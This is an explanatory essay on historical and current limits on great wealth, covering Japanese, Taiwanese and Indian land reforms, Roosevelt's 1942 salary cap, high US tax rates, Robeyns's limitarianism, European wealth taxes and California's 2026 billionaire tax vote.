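Breaking up a company usually leaves its owners as rich as before. A few twentieth-century governments limited individuals directly, by capping the land a household could hold or the income a person could keep. The most thorough attempt was in Japan, where the American-led occupation authorities of 1945 to 1952 acted against landlords and industrial families at the same time, aiming to make the country more democratic and less able to wage war.

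### Landlords in Japan

In April 1946 about 29 per cent of Japanese farmers owned no land and another 38 per cent rented part of what they farmed. Rents commonly took 50 to 60 per cent of the crop, according to *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025). Japanese governments had tried land reform before, but *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson, 1951) points out that they had never forced landlords to sell.

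The Japanese cabinet's first post-war land law, of December 1945, would have let a resident landlord keep five hectares of rented land. SCAP, Douglas MacArthur's occupation headquarters, had ordered the government to produce a reform programme by March 1946, and it found this law too weak. The law that parliament passed in October 1946 cut the limit to one hectare, with a higher figure on the northern island of Hokkaido. Landlords who lived elsewhere had to sell all their rented land. The state also bought land above three hectares from owners who farmed it themselves. In total it bought 1.74 million hectares, according to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries.

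Officials paid 40 times the 1945 rent for rice fields and 48 times for dry land. That might have been a reasonable price in 1945, but consumer prices rose by more than 610 per cent in 1946 and another 100 per cent in 1947. A sum fixed before that inflation bought about 7 per cent as much after it.

Two features of the law made evasion difficult. It was based on who held the land on 23 November 1945, so a landlord gained nothing by transferring fields to a relative afterwards. Each village also elected a land commission of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers, who knew which fields belonged to whom. Within about three years, the rented share of Japan's farmland fell from 46 to 10 per cent.

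*The Fable of Land Reform* argues that leases had worked as a form of credit for farmers, and that the reform slowed the growth of farm productivity by banning them. Even if that is right, the landlords still lost most of their land, and with it their power over the village.

### Industrial families in Japan

A *zaibatsu* was a group of companies that a family controlled through a holding company. SCAP (1945) approved a Japanese plan to dissolve the holding companies of the four largest: Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. A liquidation commission took over their shares for resale to the public. In 1947 it also took the personal shareholdings of 56 family members, who had to resign their company posts. FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”* reports that the commission received the assets of 1,200 companies. Historians usually estimate that the authorities collected, from all sources, about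 two-fifths of Japanese corporate stock.

A one-off capital levy in November 1946 took much of what the families had left. It applied to personal assets above ¥100,000, at rates that rose from 25 per cent to 90 per cent on fortunes of ¥15 million or more, according to the University of Pittsburgh. Mitsui Takanaga reported ¥47 million and owed 87 per cent of it, which left him with about ¥6 million. France had set a higher nominal top rate in 1945, with a levy of up to 100 per cent on wartime gains. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment (2026)* argues that the French levy was fairly successful, since 2.4 million households filed returns and together owed about 12 per cent of a year's national income.

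The occupation changed the companies much less. It named 325 large firms as candidates for splitting, but American businessmen and politicians objected, and the US government began to want a strong Japanese economy as a barrier to communism. The authorities eventually split 11. Mitsubishi's holding company tried to keep its old coordinating committees running informally during its liquidation. Hirai (1997) finds that this failed because the operating companies had become too independent.

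From the 1950s, many of these companies regrouped as *keiretsu*, alliances linked by a main bank, small shareholdings in one another and regular meetings of their presidents. Their managers had feared takeovers once the shares went on public sale, and some had secretly and illegally bought their own companies' stock. The old names returned, but the families did not regain control. The courts had broken up Standard Oil but let Rockefeller keep his shares, whereas in Japan most of the companies survived and the owners lost their shares.

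The reforms only partly explain the decline of Japan's rich. Moriguchi and Saez (2010) show that the income share of the top earners collapsed during the war, as inflation, destruction and government controls wiped out income from capital. The largest fortunes kept shrinking under the occupation, and top income shares stayed low for the rest of the century. Moriguchi and Saez argue that the occupation's reforms made the wartime change hard to reverse. That seems likely, though Japan's later tax system may also have contributed.

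### Taiwan's payment in rice

Taiwan's land reform came in stages, according to Kim and Wang. The government capped rents at 37.5 per cent of the crop in 1949 and began selling public land to tenants in 1951. In 1953 it set a ceiling on landlords' holdings of about three hectares of medium-grade rice land or six of dry land, bought the rest and sold it to the tenants who farmed it. Taiwan Today reports that by December the government had transferred 139,240 hectares to 194,823 families, an average of 0.7 hectares each.

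The price was two and a half times a field's yearly harvest. An owner whose field produced four tonnes of rice a year received the value of ten tonnes. Seven came as bonds that the state repaid in produce over ten years, with 4 per cent interest, and three as shares in state companies. At the capped rent, he would have earned ten tonnes from the same field in less than seven years.

Taiwan Review reports that Wolf Ladejinsky, the American adviser on both reforms, especially praised the bonds in kind because inflation could not make them worthless, as it had Japan's cash bonds. The bonds were an improvement, but both magazines belong to Taiwan's government and overstate how fairly landlords were treated. Chiang and colleagues estimate that tenants paid about 32 per cent of the market value, and say that the state overvalued the shares and that ordinary owners could hardly sell them.

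The new landowners favored political stability. In Japanese localities where the share of households receiving land was one standard deviation higher (about 25 percentage points), Chiang and colleagues find that the two main conservative parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in 1955 and the Socialists 1.5 points less. Gratitude is unlikely to explain this, since a Socialist prime minister had carried out part of the reform. In Taiwan, support for the ruling Kuomintang and hostility to opposition parties were both higher where more tenants had received land. The Kuomintang ruled under martial law until 1987, so the ceiling on landholding, which broke the landlords' power, probably helped an authoritarian party stay in office.

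### India's long notice

India's constitution gave the states authority over land. An official committee recommended ceilings on landholdings in 1949, and the first five-year plan accepted the idea soon afterwards. In January 1959 the ruling Congress party called on the states to pass ceiling laws by the end of the year, and most had done so by 1961. Large landowners therefore had about ten years to prepare.

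Many early laws set the limit per person rather than per family. In a state with a limit of 30 acres, a man with 90 could give 30 each to his wife and son and have no surplus. Other owners used *benami* holdings, registering land in the name of a servant, a dead relative or someone who did not exist. Licinius Stolo had used his son in much the same way to get round Rome's limit of 500 iugera. Owners could also claim exemptions, which in various states covered plantations, orchards, sugar-cane farms, religious trusts and farms that officials considered efficient.

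In 1972 India's central government persuaded the states to limit the land a family of five could own to 10 to 18 acres of the best irrigated land, or up to 54 acres of dry land. By then owners had already divided much of the land on paper. By the mid-1990s the states had distributed a little over 5 million acres, 1 to 2 per cent of the country's farmland, compared with 38 per cent in Japan.

Besley and Burgess (2000), in *Land reform, poverty reduction and growth*, counted the land reform laws passed by India's sixteen main states and compared them with changes in poverty between 1958 and 1992. Poverty fell more in states that had passed more reforms. The gains came from laws that protected tenants or abolished the intermediaries who collected rent between the farmer and the state, while land ceilings had no clear effect. Because the study counts laws rather than acres redistributed, it is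 good evidence that passing a ceiling act did little for the poor, but it can't show what an enforced ceiling would have done.

Ceilings may have done some harm. Ghatak and Roy (2007), in *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India*, find that land reform laws lowered farm productivity overall, and that ceiling laws were the main cause. This effect is surprising because the ceiling laws moved so little land. Perhaps owners divided their farms to stay under the limit, or stopped investing in land they might lose.

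### Did independent enforcers make the difference?

The usual explanation for the contrast is that the people enforcing the ceilings in Japan and Taiwan did not depend on landowners. A foreign army backed the Japanese reform. The Kuomintang, which had fled mainland China for Taiwan in 1949, had few ties to the island's landed families. In India, landowners sat in the state legislatures and had friends in the local offices that kept the land records.

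Comparisons within each country are better evidence than comparisons between three such different countries. Japan's cabinet set a five-hectare limit for landlords, which was cut to one hectare when the occupation insisted. The Kuomintang failed to carry out land reform on the mainland, where it depended on landlords, but then managed it in Taiwan within a year. West Bengal enforced its ceiling far more strictly than most Indian states, especially under left-wing governments whose supporters were mainly tenants and labourers. It had about 3 per cent of India's farmland but accounted for nearly a fifth of the surplus land that the states distributed. Rural 21's *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India* (2008) reports that reform also raised productivity there.

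American support for land reform was not enough when governments were not independent of landlords. The United States also promoted reform in the Philippines and South Vietnam, where landlords had close ties to the government, but Chiang and colleagues describe the results as limited.

The reformers' independence from domestic politics was a matter of degree. Taiwan's landlords formed an alliance in 1952, lobbied against the land reform bill and won substantial concessions. In Japan, agriculture ministry officials drafted the law and parties on the left and right supported its main points, so MacArthur did not impose it on a hostile country.

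The design of the law also mattered. Japan and Taiwan mostly took rented land and sold it to the person already farming it. That tenant knew who collected the rent and had a strong reason to report a false owner, because he stood to gain the field. Indian ceilings also covered land that owners farmed with hired labour, where no particular person stood to receive the surplus. Independent enforcers explain why Japan and Taiwan passed strict laws and meant to apply them, but the laws worked in large part because of the tenants' incentive to report false owners, Japan's early cut-off date and the speed of both reforms.

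### Roosevelt's $25,000 limit

On 27 April 1942, a few months after the United States entered the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that no citizen ought to have an after-tax income above $25,000 a year, roughly half a million dollars in today's money. He repeated the proposal on the radio, saying that "every available dollar should go to the war effort" (quoted in ANCHOR's *Calling for Sacrifice*).

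Congress did not enact the limit. But in October it gave the president power to stabilize wages and prices, and he used it the next day to cap salaries. Roosevelt's *Executive Order Providing for the Stabilizing of the National Economy* barred employers from paying anyone a salary of more than $25,000 after tax, or about $67,000 before tax. The order made allowances for life insurance premiums, existing debts and undue hardship.

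The order covered only salaries because the new law did not let Roosevelt limit dividends, interest or rent. A hired manager who ran a steel company would have lost part of his pay, while an heir who owned the company could have collected a million dollars in dividends. As a limit on powerful people, the order targeted the wrong group, which made it easy to criticize.

Opponents in Congress attached a repeal of the salary cap to a bill that raised the limit on government borrowing, which Roosevelt could hardly veto in wartime. Roosevelt (1943), in *Letter Against a Repeal of the $25,000 Net Salary Limitation*, asked them to keep unrelated matters out of the bill. The House passed its version by 268 votes to 131, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Rebuff to President* (1943). That version would have kept a weaker cap, letting people go on earning what they had been earning when Pearl Harbor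 was attacked. The Senate preferred to abolish the cap, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Debt Act of 1943* (1943) records, and the final act did so. It became law on 11 April 1943 without Roosevelt's signature, just over six months after his order.

### What a 91 per cent tax rate did

The United States came closer to a maximum income through ordinary taxation. The top rate of federal income tax was 94 per cent in 1944 and 1945, and 91 or 92 per cent from 1951 to 1963. For a single person, it applied only to income above $200,000. Profits from selling shares or property held for more than six months were taxed at no more than 25 per cent.

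The tax on $300,000 therefore depended heavily on where the money came from. These figures use the 1955 rates for a single person and ignore deductions.

| Source of the $300,000 | Tax | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| All salary | $247,820 | 83% |
| $100,000 salary, $200,000 long-term gains | $117,320 | 39% |
| All long-term gains | $75,000 | 25% |

Owners could also leave profits in their companies, which raised the value of their shares but not their taxable income. Hardly anyone paid 91 per cent of their income in tax. In *How Progressive is the U.S. Federal Tax System?* (2007), Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimated that the richest 0.01 per cent paid about 71 per cent of their income in all federal taxes in 1960. Less than half of that was individual income tax, and much of the rest was their share of the taxes on company profits.

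The rate people paid may still understate the effect of the legal rate. An executive who would keep only nine cents of each extra dollar had little reason to demand a huge salary, and tax records do not show the pay he would otherwise have sought. The high rates probably held down top pay. They did much less to limit control of a company, since a founder could keep all his shares, draw a modest income and become more powerful every year.

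### Robeyns's limit on riches

Those who have argued for a ceiling on wealth itself have mainly been philosophers. In *Having Too Much*, Robeyns (2023) argues that it is wrong for anyone to have more money than a person needs to flourish fully. She calls anything above that surplus money and thinks the state should tax it away or prevent people from acquiring it. Her two reasons are political equality and the urgent needs the money could meet, such as relieving extreme poverty.

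She draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano to describe four ways money becomes political power. Donors can win favours from the politicians they fund. They can decide who is able to run, because a candidate without money rarely reaches the ballot. They can shape opinion through newspapers, lobbyists and think tanks. And people who own large companies can threaten to move production abroad if voters choose a policy they dislike. Rich people are also more likely to spend money in these ways because they miss it less. A poor family that spends a hundred dollars on politics may have to go without groceries, but surplus money is by definition money its owner doesn't need for a good life.

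Robeyns measures riches by adding a household's income to the yearly pension, or annuity, that its assets would buy. She subtracts taxes, the costs of earning a living and some gifts, but not political donations, because they give the donor power. She then adjusts for disability and household size. Her illustrative limit is €200,000 a year. Suppose a business owner who lives alone pays herself €60,000, and the value of her company would buy an annuity of €500,000 a year. If she pays €160,000 in tax, her total is €400,000, twice the limit, though Roosevelt's order would not have affected her.

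Critics object that the line is arbitrary. Robeyns replies that citizens could set it as they do poverty lines, by publicly debating what a full but not excessive life requires in their own time and place. She rejects a relative line, such as the richest tenth. If every Swede received an extra €20,000 a year from a new oilfield, the richest tenth would be no larger than before, even though everyone was better off.

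That is a good reason not to define riches by rank, but it does not fix the problem with the political argument. *Limitarianism and relative thresholds* argues that a relative limit would serve both of her aims better. Someone with €200,000 a year can easily outspend neighbours who have €30,000, but not neighbours who have €180,000. A limit meant to curb influence should therefore depend on what other people can spend.

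The incentive objection is that people will stop earning once they reach the limit. Robeyns notes that economists often put the revenue-maximising top tax rate at about 70 per cent. A surgeon who earns another €100,000 at that rate pays €70,000 of it in tax, but at a rate of 100 per cent she may take a holiday instead, and the state gets nothing. Robeyns accepts that this weakens her argument from urgent needs. Anyone who cares most about those needs should choose the rate that raises the most money, and perhaps encourage people to work for esteem or enjoyment rather than pay. She thinks her political argument still holds because it was never about revenue. It does, but pursuing political equality this way would leave less money for people in need.

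Volacu and Dumitru say a cap on wealth puts an excessive and inefficient burden on the rich, even if political equality is the only aim. Timmer (2018) defends limits on wealth as a good way to achieve political equality.

A third group of critics would rather limit what money can buy. A state could restrict campaign spending and fund public broadcasting. Dean Machin has proposed letting the very rich choose between a 100 per cent tax on their excess wealth and giving up some political rights. Robeyns supports some such rules but doubts they can do enough, because a billionaire who has given up his vote can still pay for a think tank and will still know ministers from school or his club.

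She is probably right that people would find ways around these rules, but they would find ways around a wealth cap too. Her formula lets people subtract gifts that make someone else better off. If the owner above gave half her company to a brother with little money of his own, and her tax fell to €110,000, her total would be €200,000 and she would no longer count as rich. Her brother might not count as rich either, and together they would still control the company. Indian landowners kept their estates in much the same way.

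## Wealth taxes and the 2026 vote in California

No democracy has adopted the kind of ceiling on riches that Robeyns defends, but many have taxed wealth. A *wealth tax* is a tax on what a person owns, minus debts, rather than on what they earn. It reaches fortunes that an income tax largely misses, such as a founder's unsold shares. In November 2026 California voters rejected what would have been the first tax on billionaires' wealth in the United States.

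### From a fortune to a tax bill

A wealth tax starts at a threshold, so officials have to work out what a person's assets are worth. Listed shares have a daily market price, but a private company or a painting that nobody has sold for thirty years does not.

California's proposal valued a private company by adding its book value, the sum of its assets, to seven and a half times its average yearly profit. Galle, Gamage and colleagues, who helped to draft the measure, write in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* that Switzerland has used this method for decades. A company with a book value of $400 million and average yearly profits of $80 million would be valued at $1 billion. Suppose a woman owns 60 per cent of it, $900 million of listed shares and a house worth $100 million, and owes $150 million. California would have exempted the house, so her taxable wealth would be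 $600 million plus $900 million minus $150 million, or $1.35 billion. A 5 per cent tax would cost her $67.5 million.

Rich people can reduce a wealth tax by buying exempt assets. Suppose a tax starts at $1 billion and exempts land, and a man has $1.5 billion in shares. Without selling any, he borrows $600 million and buys a ranch. He is as rich as before, but the debt reduces his taxable wealth to $900 million, so he pays nothing. A careful law prevents this substitution by disallowing deductions for debts that pay for exempt assets.

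Most wealth taxes apply to residents, so people can avoid them by moving away. The United States could tax its citizens' wealth wherever they live, as it already taxes their income, but a single state cannot.

### Why most wealth taxes are not caps

A wealth tax works as a cap only if it takes at least as much as the fortune earns. If a fortune *W* grows at a yearly return *r* and the state takes a share *t* at the end of each year, then after *n* years it is worth

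*W* × [(1 + *r*)(1 − *t*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

A fortune of $10 billion that earns 7 per cent a year grows to about $38.7 billion in 20 years without a tax. A yearly tax of 2 per cent on the whole fortune reduces that to about $25.8 billion. The owner ends up a third poorer than without the tax, but still more than two and a half times as rich as at the start. At this return, the fortune stops growing only if the tax rate reaches about 6.5 per cent, the point at which (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) equals 1, where *r* is the yearly return and *t* is the tax rate. These figures ignore the owner's spending, which makes little difference to a fortune of this size.

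A single levy has even less effect. After a one-time tax of 5 per cent, a fortune growing at 7 per cent a year returns to its old size in about nine months. Galle and colleagues report that the combined wealth of California's billionaires grew by 41 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, and by 30 per cent in 2025. Even at 30 per cent a year, they would recover the 5 per cent in under three months.

A flat annual wealth tax also takes a smaller share of the gains from fortunes that grow faster. A 2 per cent tax takes about three-tenths of the gain from a 7 per cent return, but all of the gain from a 2 per cent return. It therefore effectively caps the fortune of an heir who holds low-yield bonds, but barely slows the growth of a fortune held in a booming company by its founder. If the aim is to stop people from becoming too powerful, the tax should probably weigh most on the fortunes that grow fastest.

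A wealth tax can still be useful even if it only slows the growth of fortunes. Most supporters want revenue or a fairer tax system, and such a tax can raise a lot of money every year.

### Europe's repeals

Twelve members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had a wealth tax in 1990, and four had one in 2017, according to its report *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD* (2018). Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had dropped theirs. The remaining four were France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland.

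In 2026 the number of OECD countries with a general wealth tax is also four, according to the California Budget Center, a research group: Colombia, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. France is no longer among them because it replaced its general wealth tax with one on real estate in 2018. Colombia joined the OECD only in 2020, so just three of the twelve taxes from 1990 are left.

The OECD says governments repealed wealth taxes because the taxes were costly to run, raised little and often missed the very rich. Many governments also worried that capital would leave. The reasons varied by country. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1995 that the state could not tax houses on values from the 1960s while taxing shares at current prices. The government let the tax lapse rather than revalue the houses.

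Sweden's wealth tax had become hard to defend by the time parliament abolished it in 2007. Magnus Henrekson and Gunnar Du Rietz, in *The Rise and Fall of Swedish Wealth Taxation* (2014), describe how governments exempted family businesses and then, in 1997, the main owners of some listed companies. The largest shareholder of the clothing chain H&M had threatened to leave. People with ordinary savings and a valuable house still paid the tax. France made a similar exception for owners who ran their own companies and held at least a quarter of the shares.

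Both sides of the California campaign used this history. *Prop 40*, from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford University, argues that nine of twelve European countries dropped their wealth taxes because valuation, lawsuits and avoidance left little net revenue. Galle and colleagues reply that the taxes failed because of their loopholes, and that a tax on full net worth would do better. The Swedish and French cases support their claim about loopholes. But Sweden created its loophole because a rich man threatened to leave, and any country that closes such a loophole will face the same threat.

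Switzerland has avoided most of these problems. Its cantons tax wealth from fairly low thresholds, so much of the population pays, and the tax raises about 1 per cent of national income. The Swiss also do not generally tax private investors' gains on shares, so the wealth tax partly takes the place of the capital gains tax that other countries have. The wealth tax has lasted because it is broad and moderate, which also means it has never done much to limit the richest.

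### Saving, hiding and leaving

When a government raises a wealth tax, the wealth that people report usually falls. They may be saving less, which makes their fortunes smaller. They may be hiding assets or valuing them lower, which reduces only the wealth they report. Or they may have moved away with their fortunes. Each response lowers the reported total, so it takes good data to tell them apart.

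In the best-known Swiss study, *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022), Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber, Matthias Krapf and Kurt Schmidheiny compared cantons that changed their rates at different times. They estimate that a cut of one percentage point raises reported wealth by at least 43 per cent after six years. To find out why, they used individual tax records from Lucerne, which had halved its wealth tax, and neighbouring Bern. People moving in explained about 24 per cent of the increase and rising house prices another 20 per cent. Extra saving could explain little of the rest, so the researchers suspect that people had become more willing to declare what they owned.

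That is plausible, because Swiss banks do not report customers' balances to the tax office. The estimate should not be applied directly to other countries, where banks do report them. It also relies heavily on extrapolation, because few cantons charge as much as 1 per cent.

Denmark offers better evidence on saving, since its tax office receives much of its information from banks. Katrine Jakobsen, Kristian Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and Gabriel Zucman studied its wealth tax in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (2020). Denmark had one of the world's highest rates, 2.2 per cent, and cut it to 1 per cent from 1989 before abolishing the tax in 1997. It also doubled the threshold for married couples, so the researchers could compare couples with single people who were about as rich. Among the very wealthy, they compared households whose tax fell with households that gained nothing from the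 rate cut because of a ceiling on their total taxes. Wealth grew faster in the households whose tax fell, and the effect was larger among the very wealthy.

Part of such an effect comes simply from the lower tax bill, even if the owner does nothing differently. A fortune well above the threshold that is taxed at 1 per cent a year instead of 2.2 per cent is about 10 per cent larger after eight years. The researchers used a model of lifetime saving to separate this from changes in behaviour, and concluded that the tax had a sizeable long-run effect on how much the richest accumulated.

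Other Scandinavian studies are less clear about saving. David Seim's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes: Evidence from Sweden* (2017) found many taxpayers just below the tax threshold, apparently because they under-reported assets they had to declare themselves, such as cars, and not because they saved less. Marius Ring's *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* compared Norwegian households whose homes the tax office valued differently because of their location. Those with higher valuations, and so higher taxes, saved more. They may have been trying to build up the same savings despite the tax. But Ring's households were mostly well-off homeowners, and there is no particular reason to expect billionaires to worry about reaching a savings target.

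Wealth taxes drive fewer people abroad than newspapers suggest. A recent study of Sweden and Denmark, summarised by the California Budget Center, estimated that each extra percentage point of tax reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. The wider economic effects were small, because other companies took over much of the business. Within Spain and Switzerland, where tax rates vary by region, the same change in the rate leads about 8 to 10 per cent of the taxpayers affected to relocate. Some of them may not really have moved, since researchers in Spain found signs that people were claiming a second home as their main one. Spain responded in 2022 with a national tax on fortunes above €3 million, which removed much of the tax advantage of living in Madrid, where the regional wealth tax had been zero.

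A wealth tax does less to limit power when rich people hide their wealth or leave than when they save less, because they keep their whole fortune instead of having a smaller one to use. Kjell Inge Røkke, one of Norway's richest men, moved to Switzerland in 2022 and still controls the Norwegian industrial group Aker.

### France and the Zucman tax

In 2025 France came close to trying a tax on only the very rich. Gabriel Zucman, who co-wrote the Danish study, proposed that anyone with more than €100 million should pay at least 2 per cent of their wealth each year in personal taxes. Those who paid less would owe the difference, so someone with €1 billion who already paid €6 million in income and other taxes would owe another €14 million. The tax would have applied to about 1,800 households, and Zucman expected it to raise roughly €20 billion a year.

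The minimum tax was meant for owners who leave their profits in holding companies and report little income. Unlike the old French wealth tax, it had no exemption for business assets, and people would have owed it for five years after leaving the country.

Critics focused on founders who were rich only on paper. The three founders of Mistral, a French AI company, each owned shares worth over €1 billion in a company that made no profit, so each would have owed more than €20 million a year without the income to pay it. Zucman suggested that they could pay in shares. Founders would then not need cash, but the state would own a growing share of every successful start-up, and some people objected to that. A group of economists also argued that the tax would raise about €5 billion once people had reacted to it, a quarter of Zucman's figure.

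The National Assembly passed the proposal in February 2025, by 116 votes to 39 in a thinly attended session. The Senate rejected it in June. The Assembly, with far more members present, then rejected it by 228 to 172 in the budget debate that October.

### Proposition 40

A trade union, SEIU United Healthcare Workers West, proposed California's wealth tax to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut in 2025. It collected enough signatures to put the measure, an amendment to the state constitution, on the ballot as Proposition 40. The California Secretary of State's official guide, *Proposition 40*, describes a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' worldwide net worth. Ninety per cent of the money was for health care, and the rest was for education, food assistance and the cost of collection.

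The tax applied to the whole fortune of anyone worth more than $1.1 billion, with a steep phase-in just below that. A person owed nothing at $1 billion and $55 million at $1.1 billion, so the tax would have taken more than half of the last $100 million. However, Galle and colleagues found only one Californian on the Forbes list between those two amounts.

The tax exempted directly held real estate and most pensions and retirement accounts. Billionaires could spread their payments over five years for an extra charge, and founders with little cash could defer the tax on shares they could not sell.

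The residence rule caused the most trouble. The tax covered anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, though it measured their wealth on 31 December. The drafters chose an early date so that nobody could avoid the tax by leaving during the campaign. Japan's land reform had also used a past date, to stop landlords from giving fields to relatives.

Japan's cutoff date, however, had already passed when the government acted. California's was still 77 days away when the union filed its proposal, by the Hoover Institution's count, and at least six billionaires, including Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, announced that they had left the state before that date. Together the six had about $536 billion, close to 30 per cent of the wealth the tax was meant to cover.

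Galle and colleagues doubted that many of these moves would count. California determines residence based on a person's home, family and business ties, which are hard to move in eleven weeks. The Hoover Institution noted that billionaires certain of winning a dispute over residence would have had no need to spend heavily against the measure. This seems right and suggests that the early date had some effect. The drafters would still have done better to choose the day they filed, although courts might have viewed that date less favorably.

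### What it would have raised

The drafters estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion. Forbes listed 213 Californian billionaires with a combined $2.18 trillion, 5 per cent of which is $109 billion. The drafters subtracted a tenth for avoidance and rounded the result. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports a similar figure, though Emmanuel Saez was also one of the drafters. Opponents expected the tax to raise much less.

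| Estimate | Revenue from the tax | Effect on income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Galle and colleagues | About $100 billion | Very small |
| Legislative Analyst, in the official guide | "Tens of billions" | Possible loss of under $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution, voter guide | About $40 billion | Net loss to the state of at least $25 billion |
| Hoover paper, as Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports it | About $30 billion | Net loss of $38.9 billion |

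The dispute over the first column is mostly about the six who left. Five per cent of the remaining wealth is about $82 billion before other adjustments. The Hoover researchers then adjusted for exempt property, lawsuits and people who had left quietly.

The second column depends on how one values taxes the state would lose in the future. If a loss starts at *L* a year and grows at rate *g*, and the state discounts future money at rate *d*, the total loss today is

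*L* / (*d* − *g*).

Suppose departing billionaires cost the state $800 million in the first year. If *d* is two percentage points above *g*, the loss is worth $40 billion, which cancels out all of Hoover's estimated revenue. If the difference is four points, the loss is worth $20 billion and the state comes out $20 billion ahead. People could reasonably choose either figure, and a confident claim that the tax would or would not lose money depends more on that choice than on what billionaires do.

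Some of the opponents' figures also look too high. Boll and colleagues estimate that the state's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, from the taxpayers' association CalTax, puts the yearly loss above that total. It counts some other taxes too, but its figure still seems to require nearly all the billionaires to leave. Fortune (2026) points out that even if every billionaire left for good, the lost income tax would take about 25 years to reach $100 billion, though that amount is the drafters' own estimate of what the wealth tax would raise.

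Both sides mostly overlooked the timing of the departures. By November the six billionaires had already left, if they had left at all, and rejecting the measure would not recover their income taxes unless they came back. Any loss therefore came more from proposing the tax than from passing it. A one-time tax gives people no reason to leave after the residence date if they believe it will not be repeated, but a yes vote could still prompt others to leave later if they feared a second levy. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy doubted that a state with California's budget problems would tax wealth only once, and the legislature could also have amended the measure by a two-thirds vote.

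### $333 million and two counter-measures

The main committee against the tax, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Brin, its largest donor, gave over $100 million. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters.

The donation was a good investment for him. Supporters of the tax put his fortune at nearly $300 billion, which implies a bill of nearly $15 billion if the state still counted him as a resident. With a bill that large, spending $100 million was worthwhile if it reduced his chance of owing it by even one percentage point.

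Besides campaigning for a no vote, the committee backed two measures of its own, Propositions 41 and 42, that conflicted with the tax. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42* explains that this measure banned new state taxes on personal property, including shares, business interests and intellectual property, as well as most retroactive taxes. Proposition 42 also voided any conflicting measure on the same ballot that received fewer yes votes, so the tax could have won a majority and still failed. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for Proposition 42.

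In October Meta disclosed a deal in which Mark Zuckerberg promised to stay in California for eight years and received non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the wealth tax. He would have paid perhaps $10 billion without giving up any control of the company. A wealth tax is based on what shares are worth, so a founder with special voting shares can give up a good deal of value while keeping the votes.

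The Associated Press reported the defeat of Proposition 40, the wealth tax, on 9 November. By that evening 5,789,026 people had voted against it and 5,159,356 for it, or 52.9 to 47.1 per cent. The vote on Proposition 42 was closer, but it had 5,612,642 yes votes in the same count, about 450,000 more than Proposition 40, so it would probably have blocked the tax even if both had passed. On 13 November the Associated Press declared that Proposition 42 had won, when it led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96 per cent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The state has until 11 December to certify the results.

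Proposition 42 restricts legislators much more than voters. Proposition 40 was a constitutional amendment, and its supporters can propose another the same way and pass it with a simple majority. The union has said it may do so in 2028. But the legislature can no longer pass a more carefully written wealth tax without going back to the voters.

### Capture or judgement?

The people who would have paid the wealth tax wrote the measure that now protects them, and they also funded most of what voters heard about the tax. This was not capture in the usual sense, because the voters decided and nobody controlled them.

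The money may have mattered. A poll reported in October had the tax ahead by 45 per cent to 43, with 12 per cent undecided. The tax lost by nearly six points, so the result would have been different if about three voters in a hundred had switched sides. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser found in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011) that spending on California ballot measures affects the outcome, whether it comes from supporters or opponents. But undecided voters often turn against ballot measures anyway, so the late swing alone is weak evidence that the money mattered.

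Voters also had reasons of their own. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax, as did both main candidates to succeed him, the largest teachers' union, the state medical association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates. Several of these groups would normally welcome more money for health and schools. The teachers' union objected that the revenue would bypass the state's guaranteed share for schools, and others objected that a one-time tax would not fill a permanent gap. Some politicians may have feared offending rich donors. Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, lost backers in the technology industry for supporting the tax. But fear of losing donors hardly explains why the teachers' union opposed it.

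Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the result as part of a long history of Californians voting against taxes. That history is more mixed than he suggests. In 2016, 63 per cent voted to extend higher income taxes on the rich. In 2022, voters rejected an extra tax on incomes above $2 million, although the ride-hailing company Lyft had spent more than $40 million supporting it. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026) reports that they approved a tax on high incomes on the same day they rejected the wealth tax. This is the best evidence that voters were judging the proposals for themselves and were willing to tax the rich, just not through a wealth tax. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody seems to have spent $333 million against the income tax.

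The vote by age fits either explanation. A majority of voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those 65 and over opposed it. Older people may be more cautious about economic experiments, and they are also the most likely to have responded to advertisements about retirement savings.

Those advertisements are the main reason to judge the two results differently. The campaign for Proposition 42 presented it as protection for pensions and savings accounts. Proposition 40 exempted most pensions and retirement accounts, and it covered savings accounts only if they belonged to billionaires. Supporters of Proposition 42 could point to the legislature's power to amend the tax, and to earlier proposals that they said would have reached ordinary savings. Still, many people probably voted to protect their retirement accounts from a tax that nobody was about to impose on them, and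 their votes protected Brin's shares. The case that money bought the result is fairly strong for Proposition 42, which won narrowly, but voters' own doubts may well have been enough to decide the result on Proposition 40.

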